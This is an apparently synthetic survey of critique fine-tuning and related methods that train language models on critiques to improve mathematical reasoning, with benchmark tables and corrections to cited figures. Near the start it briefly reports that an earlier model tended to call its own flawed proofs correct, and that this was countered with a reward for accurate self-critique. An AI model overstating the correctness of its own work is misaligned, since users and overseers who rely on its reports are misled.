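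This works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. The procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure.

Repeated analysis fails when every attempt misses the same flaw. If each analysis independently has a 10% chance of finding a subtle flaw, eight analyses will all miss it 43% of the time, and 64 will all miss it only 0.1% of the time. But analyses by the same model are not independent. If the model doesn't know that a theorem needs an extra condition, more attempts may not help.

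The best outside evidence comes from competitions. The finished model wrote and revised proofs, using up to 64 analyses to check each one, and experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. When the model did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof.

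The model had to be trained to be this honest. When asked to write and judge a proof in one go, the earlier model tended to call its proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the model's critique of it. A wrong proof presented as correct gets a reward of 0, while the same proof with an accurate account of its faults can get 0.24.

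### Reading a sample by hand

Expert reading costs too much to use on every critique, so developers mostly use it to estimate how many faults remain after automatic filtering. Small samples give only rough estimates. If a reader finds no faults in 50 critiques, the true fault rate could still be about 6%. The reader should also judge the verdict and the explanation separately, as *IF-CRITIC* did.

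People who check critiques also make mistakes. Wang, Yue and Chen print an example of a critique that missed an error. The task was to find the roots of 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5. The solution gives 4ac, a term in the quadratic formula, as 238, but the correct value is 4 × 43/5 × 28/5 = 192.64. GPT-4o repeats 238 and approves the answer. The researchers' "correct analysis" also keeps 238 and places the error in a later step.

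| Source | Roots |
|---|---|
| Solution approved by GPT-4o | (−5 ± i√4191) / 86 |
| Researchers' correction | (−25 ± 5i√213) / 86 |
| Correct roots | (−25 ± i√4191) / 86 |

The correction fixes the real part of the roots but makes the imaginary part wrong, which the original solution had right. Substituting the corrected roots into the polynomial would have revealed the mistake.

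## Critique fine-tuning: training a solver to judge answers

Wang, Yue and Chen proposed critique fine-tuning (CFT) in January 2025 to make a model better at answering questions. They used the critiques only as training material and did not aim to build a critic.

### Moving the answer into the input

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning of a solver raises log P(y | x), where x is the question and y is the answer. Critique fine-tuning (CFT) instead raises log P(c | x, y), where c is a critique of the answer. Critic training has the same objective as CFT, and the two differ only in how developers use the model afterwards.

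For a question about how many pens are in seven boxes of 12, a wrong answer might include "Seven times 12 is 74". Supervised fine-tuning on that answer makes the model more likely to write it. In critique fine-tuning (CFT), the answer is part of the input, and the model is trained to write only the critique, which explains that 7 times 12 is 84. Developers can therefore use wrong answers as training material, as long as the critiques are right.

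CFT trains a model on a different task from the one it is tested on. During training, the model is prompted to critique whether a solution is correct, but in the tests it is prompted to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. Raising the probability of a good critique also changes the probability of a correct solution, because both depend on the same parameters, but not necessarily for the better. Wang, Yue and Chen expected an improvement because people learn by analyzing answers as well as by copying them. A simpler reason to expect one is that many critiques contain a worked solution.

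### Fifty thousand critiques

The training questions came from WebInstruct, a web collection. About 65% of it is mathematics, 10% business and 8% physics, with some chemistry and humanities. Language models had extracted the answers from web pages and tidied them, but nobody had verified the answers.

The prompt told GPT-4o that a student was trying to solve the question and asked for a brief explanation of whether the answer was correct, ending in "right" or "wrong."

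In one of the paper's examples, the question is how mitosis helps to maintain life. The answer lists growth, tissue repair and cell replacement, then adds that mitosis produces eggs and sperm. GPT-4o approves the rest, objects that eggs and sperm come from meiosis, and ends with "wrong". (That is true of people and other mammals. Mosses and ferns do form eggs and sperm by mitosis.)

GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct, but Wang, Yue and Chen say that over 50% of the same answers were wrong. If both figures are accurate, GPT-4o approved at least 3,000 wrong answers, which would fit the faults the researchers found when they read a sample of the critiques.

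### The three controls

The team compared CFT with supervised fine-tuning on three other sets of 50,000 examples:

- The original WebInstruct answers, errors included.
- WebInstruct answers that GPT-4o had judged correct. The team had to draw these from a larger pool, so the questions are not all the same.
- GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions.

The most important comparison is with a model trained on GPT-4o's answers to the same questions. A model trained on GPT-4o's critiques would probably beat one trained on unchecked web answers simply because it learns from GPT-4o. When both models learn from GPT-4o, the comparison comes much closer to isolating the effect of critiques.

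It still leaves some differences. The CFT model is also given a web answer to each question, and the control is not. The answer format may matter too. The team told GPT-4o to end its answers with "Answer:" and the result, whereas the models are prompted at test time to put the result in a box. A model that had learned the first format could lose points if the grading program looked only for boxes.

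The team trained three base models (pretrained but not instruction-tuned) for one pass over each dataset. At 512 examples per update, one pass takes about 98 updates. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with CFT had reached most of its final accuracy by update 30, after roughly 15,000 critiques.

### Results on six mathematics tests

The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on six tests: GSM8K, MATH, Minerva-Math (university-level science and mathematics questions), OlympiadBench, and two sets from American school competitions, AIME24 and AMC23.

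| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| SFT on the original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| SFT on answers GPT-4o approved | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| CFT on GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

CFT beat the same-teacher control on all three models, by 3.5, 11.8 and 6.7 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best control was instead the approved web answers, which CFT beat by 10.4 points.

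Training on the original answers, about half of which are wrong, predictably made every model worse. When CFT used the same answers as input instead, every model improved.

Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers left Qwen2.5-7B slightly worse than before, and its score on the easy GSM8K questions fell from 85.4% to 77.4%. The training probably disturbed how the model lays out an answer or how carefully it works, rather than its ability to do school arithmetic. CFT contains no examples of answering a bare question, so it may have disturbed those habits less. If so, some of the 11.8 points come from avoiding this damage, not from what the critiques taught.

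For each model, the team reported the saved version that scored highest on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test. This is a design flaw because MATH is also one of the six reported tests, so its scores are somewhat inflated. But the team did this for every method, and CFT's lead holds without MATH. On the average of the other five tests, it leads the same-teacher control by 2.1, 9.0 and 6.6 points.

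The competition sets are too small to support strong conclusions. AIME24 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved six of them after CFT and four after training on GPT-4o's answers. On AMC23, which has 40 questions, the difference was also two questions. Minerva-Math contributed the most to CFT's lead, with a score of 42.3% against 25.7%.

### What happened when the team changed the recipe

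Wang, Yue and Chen varied the ingredients one at a time, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The average with the standard recipe was 57.1.

| Change | Average |
|---|---|
| Shorter critiques | 55.2 |
| Critiques of the model's own answers | 55.1 |
| Ordinary SFT data mixed in | 54.8 |
| Questions and answers from MetaMathQA | 53.3 |
| Questions and answers from NuminaMath | 53.2 |
| Critiques by GPT-4o-mini | 52.0 |

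CFT's advantage does not seem to come only from the length of its critiques, though longer texts do give the model more tokens to learn from. With shorter critiques, CFT scored 1.9 points below the standard recipe but still 4.8 points above training on GPT-4o's answers.

The source of the flawed answers mattered little. When GPT-4o critiqued answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written itself, the average score fell by two points, mostly because of a drop on Minerva-Math. Scores on GSM8K and OlympiadBench rose slightly. This is convenient for developers, since a model can always supply its own answers.

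The teacher mattered more. When GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, wrote the critiques, the average dropped to 52.0. Wang, Yue and Chen compare this with the 40.4 from training on approved web answers, which is a weak baseline. They did not train a model on GPT-4o-mini's own answers, so we don't know how much of the 52.0 depends on the critique format. But it is 1.6 points above the result from training on answers by the stronger GPT-4o. This small lead suggests that training on critiques instead of answers can make up for a weaker teacher.

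MetaMathQA and NuminaMath are large collections of mathematics problems with solutions. Supervised fine-tuning on their original solutions gave averages of 37.5 and 47.3, compared with 35.1 for the WebInstruct answers. With CFT, the order reversed and WebInstruct scored highest. Wang, Yue and Chen conclude that solution quality does not determine how well CFT works, and they attribute WebInstruct's result to its wider range of topics. Its larger share of wrong answers could be another reason.

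These comparisons across collections don't isolate the effect of training on critiques, because GPT-4o wrote the critiques while the solutions came with each collection. CFT's advantage of 15.8 points on MetaMathQA and 5.9 on NuminaMath therefore includes whatever the models gained from having a better teacher.

Adding ordinary SFT data to the critiques did not help either. The mixture scored 2.3 points lower than critiques alone.

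### A better solver, but not a reliable judge of its own work

The team tested whether a model trained on 50,000 critiques was good at checking its own solutions, using two methods. In the first, the model solved a problem, critiqued its solution and corrected it, all in one output. In the second, it wrote the critique separately and started again whenever its verdict was "incorrect", for up to eight attempts.

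Both did worse than answering directly, which scored 80.2% on MATH at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. Repeated attempts need some randomness, or the model would write the same solution again. At temperature 0.1, the separate critiques scored 77.9% and the single output scored 77.2%.

Part of that loss comes from the randomness of sampling, since direct answers at a temperature of 0.1 scored only 78.8%. At equal temperatures, self-critique lowered accuracy on MATH by between about half a point and two points. On Minerva-Math at the highest temperature, 0.6, it did marginally better than direct answers. Overall, self-critique used more computing and brought no gain.

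Two examples from the paper show how unreliable the verdicts were. Chandra has four bowls in different colors and a glass to match each one, and the question is how many pairings of a bowl and a glass are possible. The answer is 4 × 4 = 16. In one attempt the model matched each bowl only with the glass of the same color, answered 1, and approved its own reasoning, although the question gives a blue bowl with a yellow glass as an example. In another attempt it correctly answered 16, then rejected the solution for assuming that colors must match, an assumption the solution had not made.

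The CFT model was trained to critique answers from other sources, and it may find its own answers harder to critique. Tsui's experiments, described earlier, showed this difference in other models. Still, the result makes it less likely that CFT works by teaching a model to catch its own mistakes while it solves a problem.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

The paper claims that CFT needs far less compute than SimpleRL, an open reproduction of the way DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model. Both runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. SimpleRL's developers used 32 H100 processors for a day and a half, or 1,152 GPU hours, while CFT took one hour on eight of the same processors.

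| | CFT | SimpleRL-Zero | SimpleRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Critiques | RL only | Distillation, then RL |
| GPU hours | 8 | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| Average on five tests | 50.2 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| AIME24 problems solved, of 30 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Average without AIME24 | 57.8 | 52.8 | 57.0 |

On these figures, CFT matched reinforcement learning with less than a hundredth of the compute. SimpleRL's slight lead comes from AIME24, which has only 30 problems, so the result could easily have been different. But AIME24 is also the hardest test in the set, where a real advantage of reinforcement learning would be likely to show.

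The eight GPU hours leave out the computing GPT-4o used to write 50,000 critiques and the much larger investment in GPT-4o itself. SimpleRL-Zero had no teacher and learned from its own attempts at about 8,000 problems with known answers. So CFT can transfer ability from a stronger model with little training compute, while reinforcement learning can work when no stronger model exists.

Wang, Yue and Chen make a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Qwen's developers trained from the same base model on 2.5 million examples. Over seven tests, CFT averaged 48.1 and the official model averaged 44.6. But the official model did better on MATH, scoring 83.6% to CFT's 80.2%. CFT gained most of its lead on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which cover physics, chemistry and other subjects. WebInstruct also covers those subjects, so the choice of questions may explain the lead just as well as the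 critiques do.

They also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a larger, already instruction-tuned model, on 4,000 critiques. Its score rose by 3.0 points on GPQA, 3.5 on TheoremQA (which tests applying theorems), and 5.0 on AMC23 (two questions). The base models gained much more.

### Critiques of solutions to one problem

CFT reached most of its benefit after a fraction of the 50,000 examples, so even fewer might be enough. Wang, Nie and colleagues tried CFT on the sail problem, training models on the 600 critiques described in the previous section. Wang, Yang and colleagues had already used the same problem for reinforcement learning.

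Each update used 512 examples, so training went through all 600 critiques in little more than one update. The team saved a version of the model every ten updates, so the first saved version had already been trained on each critique eight or nine times.

The team fixed one flaw of the earlier study by using 500 MATH problems that are not in MATH-500 to choose among checkpoints. They also averaged scores on the three smallest tests over 32 runs, which removes much of the luck in sampling answers, though a set of 30 questions is still a narrow test.

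For comparison, they ran supervised fine-tuning on 600 correct solutions to the sail problem, written by the same seven teachers, and on all 40,900 problems in the DeepScaleR dataset, which includes the sail problem. The reinforcement learning scores come from the earlier study by Wang, Yang and colleagues. All scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before | SFT, one problem | SFT, full dataset | RL, one problem | CFT, one problem |
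|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 18.5 | 22.2 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 15.4 | 16.5 | 19.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 22.9 | 28.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 25.8 | – | 36.0 |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the full dataset, the paper's text has 25.6 in both the preprint and the conference version. The six scores in the table average 28.9.)

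Critiques of solutions to one problem can add 14.9 points to a model's average, while 40,900 problems with solutions add 1.6. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions to the sail problem made every model worse. That control used the same teachers, but it is weak because the input was the same question 600 times, and the model could do little except memorize the reply. In CFT, the input contained 100 different solutions by ten models, some right and some wrong.

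The starting score is less certain than the table suggests. Hochlehnert and colleagues had re-measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B under standardized conditions and got 32.2. Measured from that score, the gain is 10.0 points, a third smaller than with the original starting score. On AIME24, the CFT model's 18.8% is slightly below the untrained model's re-measured 20.7%. The CFT model might also score higher under those conditions, but Wang, Nie and colleagues do not report such a result.

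CFT's lead over reinforcement learning depends on one test, Minerva-Math, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.4% after CFT and 27.9% after reinforcement learning. On the other five tests, the averages are 42.5% and 42.6%. But CFT took only about 5 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning needed more than 120 to reach a similar score on MATH-500. The teachers add little computation here, since 700 critiques of about 600 tokens each total less than half a million tokens.

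### What one problem can teach

A single question about a sail can't teach a model competition mathematics. Wang, Nie and colleagues say that CFT "unleashes" abilities the model already has from pretraining, and several of their results support this.

One is a test question about the average of the two smallest positive solutions of 14u ≡ 46 (mod 100), the smallest positive integers u for which 14u ends in 46. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote some code, made up its output, and settled on 34 and 79. Neither works, because 14 × 34 is 476 and 14 × 79 is 1106. Their average is 56.5, so the model dropped the half and answered 56. After 20 updates, it reduced the equation to 7u ≡ 23 (mod 50), found 39 and 89, and gave the correct average of 64. The sail problem involves no modular arithmetic, so the model must have learned the method before these updates.

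After 50 updates, the model solved the question again but ended its answer with "Conclusion: right", a closing line it had carried over from the critiques even though this task did not need one.

The same thing happened across subjects. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques for one problem from each of three logic tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard: Causal Understanding (questions about causes), DisambiguationQA (identifying what a pronoun refers to), and Time Arithmetic (calculations with dates and times).

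| CFT on one problem from | Causal Understanding | DisambiguationQA | Time Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Causal Understanding | 41.5% | 25.0% | 9.0% |
| DisambiguationQA | 34.5% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| Time Arithmetic | 37.0% | 28.3% | 14.0% |

Training on critiques of a time calculation improved the model's handling of pronouns more than training on critiques of a pronoun question did. The time critiques can't have taught it anything about pronouns, so they probably got it to work more carefully, or just to finish with an answer in the expected form. Time Arithmetic was the only task where training on a problem from the same task clearly helped more than training on one from another task. Supervised fine-tuning on a single problem helped much less. When that problem came from the task being tested, the model scored 27.5%, 9.2% and 5.0% on the three tasks.

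If CFT mainly draws out existing ability, the choice of model matters a great deal, as it did when Gandhi and colleagues compared Qwen with Llama. Wang, Nie and colleagues cite research in which Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially under reinforcement learning with random or incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models did not. They present this as a weakness of reinforcement learning, but it also applies to their own method, because three of their four models are Qwen models. The result for Llama-3.2-3B is therefore more informative. That model gained 4.2 points, a real improvement but far less than the headline figure.

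### Choosing the problem and the solutions

The sail problem was the best of the four the team tried. To measure difficulty, they had another model grade 100 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving half a point for each partly correct one.

| Problem | Points out of 100 | Average after CFT |
|---|---|---|
| Wind on a sail | 49 | 42.2 |
| Common divisors of 9240 and 13860 | 93 | 37.9 |
| A circle through three points | 83 | 38.7 |
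| The 2023rd derivative of xeˣ | 10 | 36.3 |
| All four together | 58.8 | 40.1 |

Wang, Nie and colleagues conclude that a moderately difficult problem works best, because it produces both right and wrong solutions to critique. This is plausible, but they tried only one such problem. A developer who picks a problem in advance should expect a result closer to 38.8, the mean of the four single-problem results, than to 42.2. Using all four problems did no better than using the best one.

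Variety among the solutions helped. The average was 42.2 when the 100 solutions came from a mixture of ten models, compared with 37.6 when they all came from Phi-4-reasoning-plus and 38.7 when they all came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was no better as a source, even though it is the stronger model. In the earlier study, critiques of one model's own answers did nearly as well as critiques of web answers, but the 50,000 questions already supplied plenty of variety. With only one problem, all the variety has to come from the solutions.

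### Models that already reason well

Both studies started mainly from base models with little or no further training. When Wang, Nie and colleagues applied their method to models that were already strong at reasoning, the results were mixed. They mention this as a limitation but give no figures.

Because short critiques had made a large reasoning model worse, *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* used the CFT formula to train each model on its own long, filtered critiques of its own answers. As a control, it trained the same models on an equal number of their own correct answers. The scores are averages over two years of AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA, with 16 attempts at each problem.

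| Model | Before | Trained on its own answers | Trained on its own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 47.2 | 46.1 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

Training on critiques worked better than training on answers in all four cases, with no stronger teacher and no outside help except the answer key used for filtering. But the gains over the starting models were only 0.1 to 3.2 points, compared with 7 to 19 for the base models in the first study. Reasoning models already check and revise their work as they go, so training on critiques has less to add.

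By late 2026, researchers were applying the idea to agents, which act in many steps. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) trains them on an expert model's critiques and, as in CFT, uses no critiques after training. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, used no teacher model. Their agent, built on Qwen3.5-4B, attempted software repairs, received the test results, and wrote an explanation of what had gone right or wrong. Training it to predict only those explanations, not its actions, raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 44.2% to 49.2%.

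## Choosing the training target: answers, critiques or corrected answers

A developer who has a question, a flawed answer and a teacher model can train the solver on the teacher's critique of that answer, its corrected version, a critique followed by a correction, or the teacher's own answer to the question. The best target depends largely on the starting model.

### Four objectives

In the pens example, let x be the question and y the answer containing "Seven times 12 is 74". The teacher can write a critique c and a corrected answer r. It can also ignore y and write an answer a of its own. Training then maximizes one of these:

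- Teacher's answer: log p(a | x)
- Critique (CFT): log p(c | x, y)
- Corrected answer, with the critique as input: log p(r | x, y, c)
- Critique followed by a corrected answer: log p(c, r | x, y)

The probability of two texts in a row is a product, so the objective for a critique plus a correction is a sum of two others:

log p(c, r | x, y) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(r | x, y, c)

A model trained this way learns to write critiques, as in CFT, and also to act on them. Developers usually let it do both after training: it answers, critiques its answer and revises. Models trained on any of the other three targets just answer the question. (Reinforcement learning offers a further option. *Critique-Coder* (2025) rewards correct verdicts instead of having the model imitate a critique.)

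### Training on corrected answers

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, tried the corrected answer as a target. They present Critique-Guided Distillation (CGD) as an improvement on CFT, so their comparison of the two comes from the developers of a rival method. They prepare the data and train as follows:

1. The student model answers a question.
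2. The teacher critiques the answer. The prompt asks it to explain the errors without directly giving the full solution.
3. The teacher reads the question, the answer and the critique, and writes a corrected answer.
4. The student sees the same three texts and learns to write the corrected answer.

One training example asks for the mass of nitride ions that contain 2.408 × 10²⁴ electrons. The student divides by 7, the number of electrons in a neutral nitrogen atom. In the critique, the teacher correctly objects that a nitride ion has 10, then works out the whole solution, 5.605 × 10⁻³ kg, despite the instruction not to. The corrected answer gives the same figure, which contains a small multiplication error (it should be 5.601 × 10⁻³ kg). The teacher also misses the student's second mistake, a factor-of-ten error in the next step.

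The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests. The students learned from WebInstruct questions except where the table says otherwise.

| Student | Before | Teacher's answers | CFT | CGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.3 | 43.7 | 41.5 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MetaMathQA questions | 41.3 | 43.4 | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| S1.1-3B | 39.7 | 41.7 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 26.2 | – | 28.2 | 31.4 |
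| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 30.5 | – | 31.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | – | 42.2 | 49.0 |

Two of these averages differ from those printed in the paper, which do not match its scores on the individual tests. The paper gives 46.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after CFT and 35.4 for S1.1-3B before training. Correcting the first average widens CGD's lead over CFT on the Qwen model from 2.1 points to 6.8. Correcting the second reduces CGD's gain over the untrained S1.1-3B from 10.7 points to 6.4.

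Within each row, CFT and CGD used the same teacher, and CGD scored higher every time. Some of the margins depend on AMC23, which has only 40 questions. In the first row, the Llama model solved 15 of them after CGD, 11 after training on the teacher's answers and nine after CFT. Without AMC23, CGD's average lead over CFT falls from 5.4 points to about 3, and its lead over training on the teacher's answers falls from 3.2 to about 1.6. For OLMo-2, the lead over CFT falls from 2.8 points to 1.

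CFT did worse than training on the teacher's answers in two of the three rows that include both. Wang, Yue and Chen found that CFT did better on all three of their models. Those were base models, while the Llama model and S1.1-3B had already had instruction or reasoning training. This difference can't fully explain the results, because CFT beat training on the teacher's answers by 2.1 points on the same Llama model when the questions came from MetaMathQA.

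CFT was also more sensitive than CGD to the learning rate. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues mostly used a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. When they raised it to 5 × 10⁻⁶, the rate in the original CFT study, the Llama model's average on six tests fell from 39.3 to 30.1 with CFT and from 44.8 to 42.2 with CGD. The original study used much larger batches, so its training took only about 98 updates, compared with roughly 1,560 in the later study. The drop may therefore reflect too much CFT more than a flaw in the original recipe.

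It is less obvious why a critique in the input should help a model that will not have one later. To test this, the team trained a model on the same corrected answers without the critiques. They report relative drops of up to 114% on AMC23. A score can't fall by more than 100%, so they probably divided by the lower score. A fall of eight questions, from 37.5% to 17.5%, would give that figure. The model would then score lower than it did before any training, which suggests that rewriting flawed answers without an explanation of the flaws is poor training for solving problems.

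### Loss of instruction following

IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that CFT greatly lowered the Llama model's score, whereas Wang, Yue and Chen had reported a gain on the same test using the same 50,000 GPT-4o critiques.

| IFEval score | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
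| Before training | 76.9 | 26.6 |
| Teacher's answers | 77.5 | 32.5 |
| CFT on GPT-4o's critiques | 55.6 | 33.5 |
| CGD | 76.1 | – |

The results are compatible because the models differed greatly in how well they followed instructions before CFT. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model with little training in following instructions, so it had little of that ability to lose. Training on GPT-4o's answers improved it almost as much as training on the critiques did, so most of its gain probably came from practice at responding to requests of any kind. The Llama model had already learned to follow instructions, and CFT disrupted that ability, but it still followed far more instructions than the Qwen model did after its gain.

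Two sample answers illustrate the disruption. The first question is whether a graph can have nine vertices with 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 connections, to be answered "True" or "False" in a box. The correct answer is "True". The CFT model's answer misinterprets the numbers but accepts the sequence as possible, then ends with "Conclusion: right", the closing line of a critique. The CGD model's answer ends properly with "True", although its reasoning is also wrong because it joins the three vertices that should have one connection each into a triangle, which would give each of them two.

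In the second sample, the CFT model correctly proves that multiplying by a certain matrix is reversible, and again ends with "Conclusion: right". The CGD model gives a false formula for reversing it, but ends with the requested "True". A program that checks only for the final answer would score the CGD model higher both times. Formatting may therefore explain some of CFT's deficit in mathematics.

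Kapusuzoglu and colleagues blame the loss of instruction following on the CFT objective itself, but they have not ruled out other causes. The only CFT model they tested on IFEval was trained on GPT-4o's critiques, whereas the other methods used texts by a larger Llama model, so the teacher changed along with the training target. They also did not test whether fewer updates would have preserved instruction following.

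Other kinds of fine-tuning can cause similar damage. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which models got worse at general tasks after training on mathematics, or lost skills after training on text unlike their own output. But it also cites studies in which fine-tuned models generalized well when the data was good, the training was long enough and the starting model was strong.

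### Short critiques and models that reason at length

Training on short critiques can also disrupt a model's ability to reason at length. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, from January 2026, compares several training targets for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The scores are for AIME 2024, averaged over 16 attempts at each of the 30 problems.

| Training target | Score |
|---|---|
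| No further training | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o's short critiques | 44.8 |
| The model's own answers | 57.9 |
| The model's own long critiques | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1's answers | 59.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1's long critiques | 60.2 |

The short critiques were the WebInstruct data that had greatly improved base models. After training on them, this model solved about three fewer problems out of 30. A likely reason is that it learned to reach a verdict after a few hundred words, when it needs thousands to solve a competition problem. But the short critiques also came from a different teacher and covered different questions. Training on shortened versions of DeepSeek-R1's critiques would isolate the effect of length.

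Among the long texts, training on critiques instead of answers made little difference. Training on DeepSeek-R1's critiques scored one point higher than training on its answers, a gap equivalent to less than a third of a test problem.

### Training on a critique and a revision

*Double-Checker* also starts from models that reason at length, but trains them to write a critique followed by a revised solution. Such models may be unable to critique a finished answer, even though they often mention checking their work. When prompted to review its own solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote no informative critiques, while 8.5% of the 32-billion-parameter model's critiques were informative.

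The team built a training set of 1,730 examples with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B as teachers. If the initial answer was wrong, the teacher wrote a critique and then a new solution, and the team kept the example only if the new answer matched the answer key. If the initial answer was right, the example contained a critique confirming it. The set also included ordinary questions with full solutions, so that the model would still be trained to answer directly.

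After training, the model answers a question and critiques a short summary of its solution. It stops if the verdict is "correct" and otherwise tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The control model learned from solutions to the same problems, without critiques.

| AIME 2024 | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.7 | 72.1 |
| Trained on answers only | 57.1 | 74.6 |
| Double-Checker, first answer | 57.3 | 77.7 |
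| Double-Checker, after one round | 62.7 | 79.8 |

The smaller model's first answers to these problems were no more accurate than the control's. Its improvement came from revision, and it reached 66.4% with three rounds. The larger model's first answers were already 3.1 points ahead of the control's, so its training helped even without revision. Rounds of revision after the first did not improve its results further.

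Revision takes more compute. On AIME 2024, the 7B model wrote about 13,500 tokens for its first answer and 24,900 in total after three rounds, while the control got only one attempt. A fairer comparison would let the control generate the same number of tokens, for example by answering twice and choosing between the results.

The average over five tests exaggerates the benefit for the smaller model. Double-Checker scored 61.9 and the control 53.9, but much of that gap comes from GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with four options. The untrained model scored 20.7% on it, worse than guessing. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* has 47.1% for the same model, so the Double-Checker team's settings must have prevented it from giving answers it could work out. Without GPQA, Double-Checker's lead over the control falls from 8 points to 4.9. (The abstract says that accuracy on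 AIME rose "from 4.4% to 18.2%". These are meant as gains, and the largest gain in the results table is 14.2 points.)

Double-Checker's gains depended on the direct solutions in its training set. Without them, the 7B model averaged 52.8, slightly below the control. For CFT, adding ordinary solutions lowered the average, most of all when Wang, Yue and Chen trained on them after the critiques (51.6, compared with 57.1 for critiques alone). Those solutions came from another dataset, AceMath, which produced an average of only 49.7 when used alone. Double-Checker's solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and matched the long reasoning that the model needed to keep. Direct solutions can therefore preserve a skill or dilute better data, depending on their quality and on what the model can already do.

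### Why might critiques make a better solver?

Critique fine-tuning may work by teaching a model to find errors, as its name suggests. At least three other explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

When GPT-4o finds an error, it often goes on to solve the problem, so CFT might be just another way of training on the teacher's solutions. The best evidence against this is that in the original study, CFT beat training on GPT-4o's own answers, although differences in answer format may explain part of its lead.

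*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* comes closer to separating the effects of different kinds of critique. Training its 7B model on 1,000 critiques of wrong answers raised the average score from 58.5 to 60.8. Adding 500 critiques of correct answers raised it to 61.7, but adding 3,000 instead gave 60.2. Most of the gain came from critiques of wrong answers. But these critiques both identify the mistake and give the correct answer, so either part could be responsible.

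**The CFT model trains on more varied text.** In the experiment with a single problem about a sail, Wang, Nie and colleagues gave the CFT model 100 different solutions to critique, while the control got the same question every time. This variety could have helped the CFT model, since Yu and colleagues cite research showing that varied prompts help fine-tuned models generalize.

Variety in the training data seems to explain only part of CFT's advantage. On the sail problem, CFT kept at least two-thirds of its gain when all the solutions came from one model instead of ten. In the larger study, CFT still did better when both models trained on the same 50,000 questions, with one critique or one GPT-4o answer per question.

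The best explanation for the size of the gains is that training brings out abilities the model already has. This would explain why models gained so much from critiques of a single problem, and why random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math models but not Llama or OLMo. In tests by Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, CFT with the same GPT-4o critiques raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by about 21 points and the Llama model's by about 2.

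Still, model family alone does not explain the difference. DeepSeek-Math-7B, a base model from outside the Qwen family, gained 7.2 points from CFT. S1.1-3B, a Qwen-family model that had already learned to reason at length, lost 0.8. The models that gained most had strong mathematical pretraining and little training afterwards. To separate the effects of pretraining and later training, a developer would need to compare base and tuned versions of models from several families.

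CGD's results on AIME 2024 fit this account too. With one attempt per problem, the Llama model solved one of 30 problems before training and five after. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 36.7% of the problems at least once before training and 37.8% after. So training mostly made correct solutions more likely and added few problems that the model couldn't already solve. On AIME 2025, the trained model kept a larger lead at 32 attempts, 20.0% to 12.2%, though scores varied a lot between runs. Yu and colleagues describe the same disagreement about fine-tuning in general. In one study, ten examples with corrupted content were enough to improve reasoning, while in others, fine-tuning increased the number of problems a model could solve in many attempts.

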